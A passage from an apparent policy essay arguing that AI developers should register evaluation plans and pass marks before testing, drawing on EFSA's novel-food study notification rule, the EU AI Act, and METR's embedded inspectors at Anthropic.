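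A notification contains much less than the plan for Wren 4. It doesn't include a pass mark, and it includes a detailed method only when a company wants to renew an existing approval. EFSA then also asks the public to comment on the study design. Food companies don't need to register a pass mark because EFSA judges their results. AI developers mostly judge their own, so an AI version of the rule would need to require a pass mark.

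EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives a corresponding application and decides which parts of the studies to disclose. A company can ask EFSA to keep manufacturing methods and exact recipes confidential, except where they matter to the safety assessment. An AI registry could apply the same test to elicitation methods and also withhold details that would help an attacker.

### What happened to the applications

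Companies and laboratories had notified 26,473 studies by November 2024, according to EFSA (2024). Many companies got the procedure wrong at first. NutraIngredients counted 51 new applications for novel foods since the rule took effect. EFSA had reviewed 19 of them and ended 10 because of problems with notification. Those 10 applications contained 74 studies covered by the rule, and the companies had notified only 5 of them properly.

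*The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) examines 292 applications submitted from 2018 to 2024. EFSA had rejected 30 under Article 32b by October 2024.

| Year submitted | Applications | Rejected under Article 32b | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| 2022 | 39 | 10 | 26% |
| 2023 | 34 | 7 | 21% |

Rejections fell mostly because companies submitted fewer applications. The 2021 share would be higher without the applications that arrived before the rule applied, and some of the later applications were still waiting for a first check. The rejections far outnumber the eight cases Le Bloch and colleagues found in which EFSA completed an assessment and gave a negative opinion because of safety concerns.

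So companies actually face this sanction, unlike the American fines. It is less clear that the sanction has uncovered hidden results. In the early cases, companies had generally notified their animal and human safety studies on time. Most of the tests EFSA objected to were routine, such as measurements of what the food contains and how long it keeps. Only one of the 10 applications left out a study the company had notified, and that application had other faults too. The figures show that companies lose time when they break the rule, but they can't show how many companies now submit a study with bad results that they would once have hidden.

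The European feed-ingredients industry complained in FEFANA's *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025) that notification creates disproportionate paperwork, especially for small businesses. Le Bloch and colleagues, who work for a food-industry consultancy, found that EFSA took an average of 297 days to reject an application over notification, and the six-month wait comes on top of that. A developer that filed a day late because of a clerical error would have good reason to resent such a delay. Much of the delay comes from slow checking, though, and a registry could compare a list of tests with a list of plans in minutes.

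### Refusing results when there is no application

American and European developers don't need government approval to release a general-purpose model, so a regulator can't enforce registration by withholding approval. It could instead refuse to count unregistered tests as evidence. If Larkfield sent the AI Office a safety report based on an unregistered test, the Office could disregard that test and ask what other evidence Larkfield had.

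Governments could make a registered evaluation plan a condition of their contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends making audits a condition, particularly in fields such as health and defence. A registration requirement would put pressure only on developers that want government business, and a government in a hurry to buy a model could waive it.

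The penalty would also need to be different. A novel food takes about two and a half years to go from submission to a published opinion, so a six-month delay adds roughly a fifth to that time. The same delay would hurt an AI developer much more, because its model may have a successor by then. Developers would know that a regulator might hesitate to impose such a penalty for a late form.

Repeating the test would be a better penalty. Food law avoids requiring this partly because repeat tests would use more animals, and companies whose applications EFSA ended didn't have to redo theirs. A developer can usually rerun an AI test in days or weeks. If Larkfield failed to register a test, it could register a new one with fresh questions from an outsider, and the unregistered result would not count. An honest developer would lose a little time, while one that had picked its luckiest run would probably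 also lose its pass.

### Which current rules could require a plan

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could ask Larkfield for an existing plan, but neither the Act nor the current Code requires Larkfield to file a plan for each test. A revised Code could add that duty, and the Office could then enforce it without a new law, at least against developers that rely on the Code.

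Audits under Illinois' SB 315 start in 2028. Developers would need to start filing test plans before then, because auditors will need to compare the results with plans made before the tests, and they can't create those plans afterward.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it, and NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could fulfil this second promise either by filing a plan with an evaluator before testing begins or by hiring one after choosing which results to show.

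The unpublished American testing framework may offer the most convenient deadline. If developers already submit a model 30 days before release, they could submit the plan for their remaining tests at the same time. This would also help outside evaluators, who often get very little time. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test Astra, but SecureBio got only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If the plan had been registered, OpenAI would have had to explain the lost day as a deviation.

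### Six inspectors with company laptops

An alternative to registration is to let outsiders inspect the developer's records directly. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Under the terms described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

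CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic may redact material in areas such as those METR can't see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the content.

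These terms are much better than those for METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's staff to approve the post. They also follow the logic of pre-registration, because Anthropic agreed to the categories before it knew what METR would find. The categories could still cover something important, since information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

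Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Biological risk is one of the areas where selective reporting could do the most harm, so the public has reason to want independent publication there too.

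METR's earlier work shows how inspectors can help readers who can't see the evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. After Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what it had thought before the changes, much as they can with an old version of a registered plan.

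Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A bank also can't choose its regulator or end the inspection, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

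*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes ways to make auditors more independent. Companies would have to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A separate body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

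The proposal also ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Only auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception, and the proposal says the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An inspector today therefore can't promise that a developer has no hidden runs.

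### Does someone who can read every log still need a plan?

An inspector who could read every run record at Larkfield would see many of the tricks that a plan can't expose, including private trials before filing and tests that Larkfield ran after withdrawing the plan. In Kasy and Spiess's model, registration matters because the decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, but this inspector would know.

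| What a reader wants to know | With the plan and reported results | With complete run records |
|---|---|---|
| Did Larkfield try the test before filing? | No way to tell | Yes |
| Did it set the pass mark before seeing the score? | Yes, if the score didn't exist when it filed | Only if someone wrote the mark down |
| Was the failed run really a pilot? | Yes, if the plan defined pilots | Only if staff labelled it beforehand |
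| Did it skip a test it had promised? | Yes, once the result is overdue | Only if the inspector knows of the promise |
| Was the test too easy? | An expert can judge from the full plan | An expert can judge, and can try a harder test |

The main thing missing from the run records is the pass mark. Suppose the logs show 473 attempts with four failures, and Larkfield's staff say they had always meant to allow four. A model that fails 1% of the time would have about a 49% chance of passing if the test allowed four failures, compared with 5% if it allowed only one. The logs would be identical whichever mark the staff had originally chosen. The inspector could search old emails and meeting notes for the intended mark, but could check it in a minute with a dated plan.

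A plan also makes the inspector's work manageable. Reading the 473 conversations from a single test, at ten minutes each, would take one person about two weeks. An inspector with a list of registered tests can check those first, then search the rest of the records for similar unregistered runs.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats filed plans and resident inspectors as separate tools that a government could combine. The paper is about an international agreement that bans certain AI research, but its reasoning also applies to AI evaluations. Scher argues that filing a plan makes it harder for violators to claim an innocent mistake. If researchers do banned work, either the authorities misjudged the plan or the researchers bypassed the registry, which is itself a flagrant violation. Similarly, if Larkfield had a duty to register its evaluations, it would find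 it harder to explain away an unregistered run found in its logs.

Scher's list also includes ways to find work that a company leaves out of its records. One is to pay whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that nothing is missing, though Scher doubts that this would stop a skilled cheat. Both could help a registry in ways that six inspectors can't, because the person who ran a hidden test already knows where the evidence is.

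Inspectors, like developers, would need to write down before the scores arrive what would change their minds. METR's staff at Anthropic may see early scores on the same screens as the company's employees, after which they can no longer set a pass mark without knowing the result. They could then decide that a worrying score is within an acceptable range, or that a harmless one is alarming, and the public couldn't check the logs to tell. Since METR already has staff at Anthropic, it could also confirm the date of each plan Anthropic files and publish a count of the plans still without a result.
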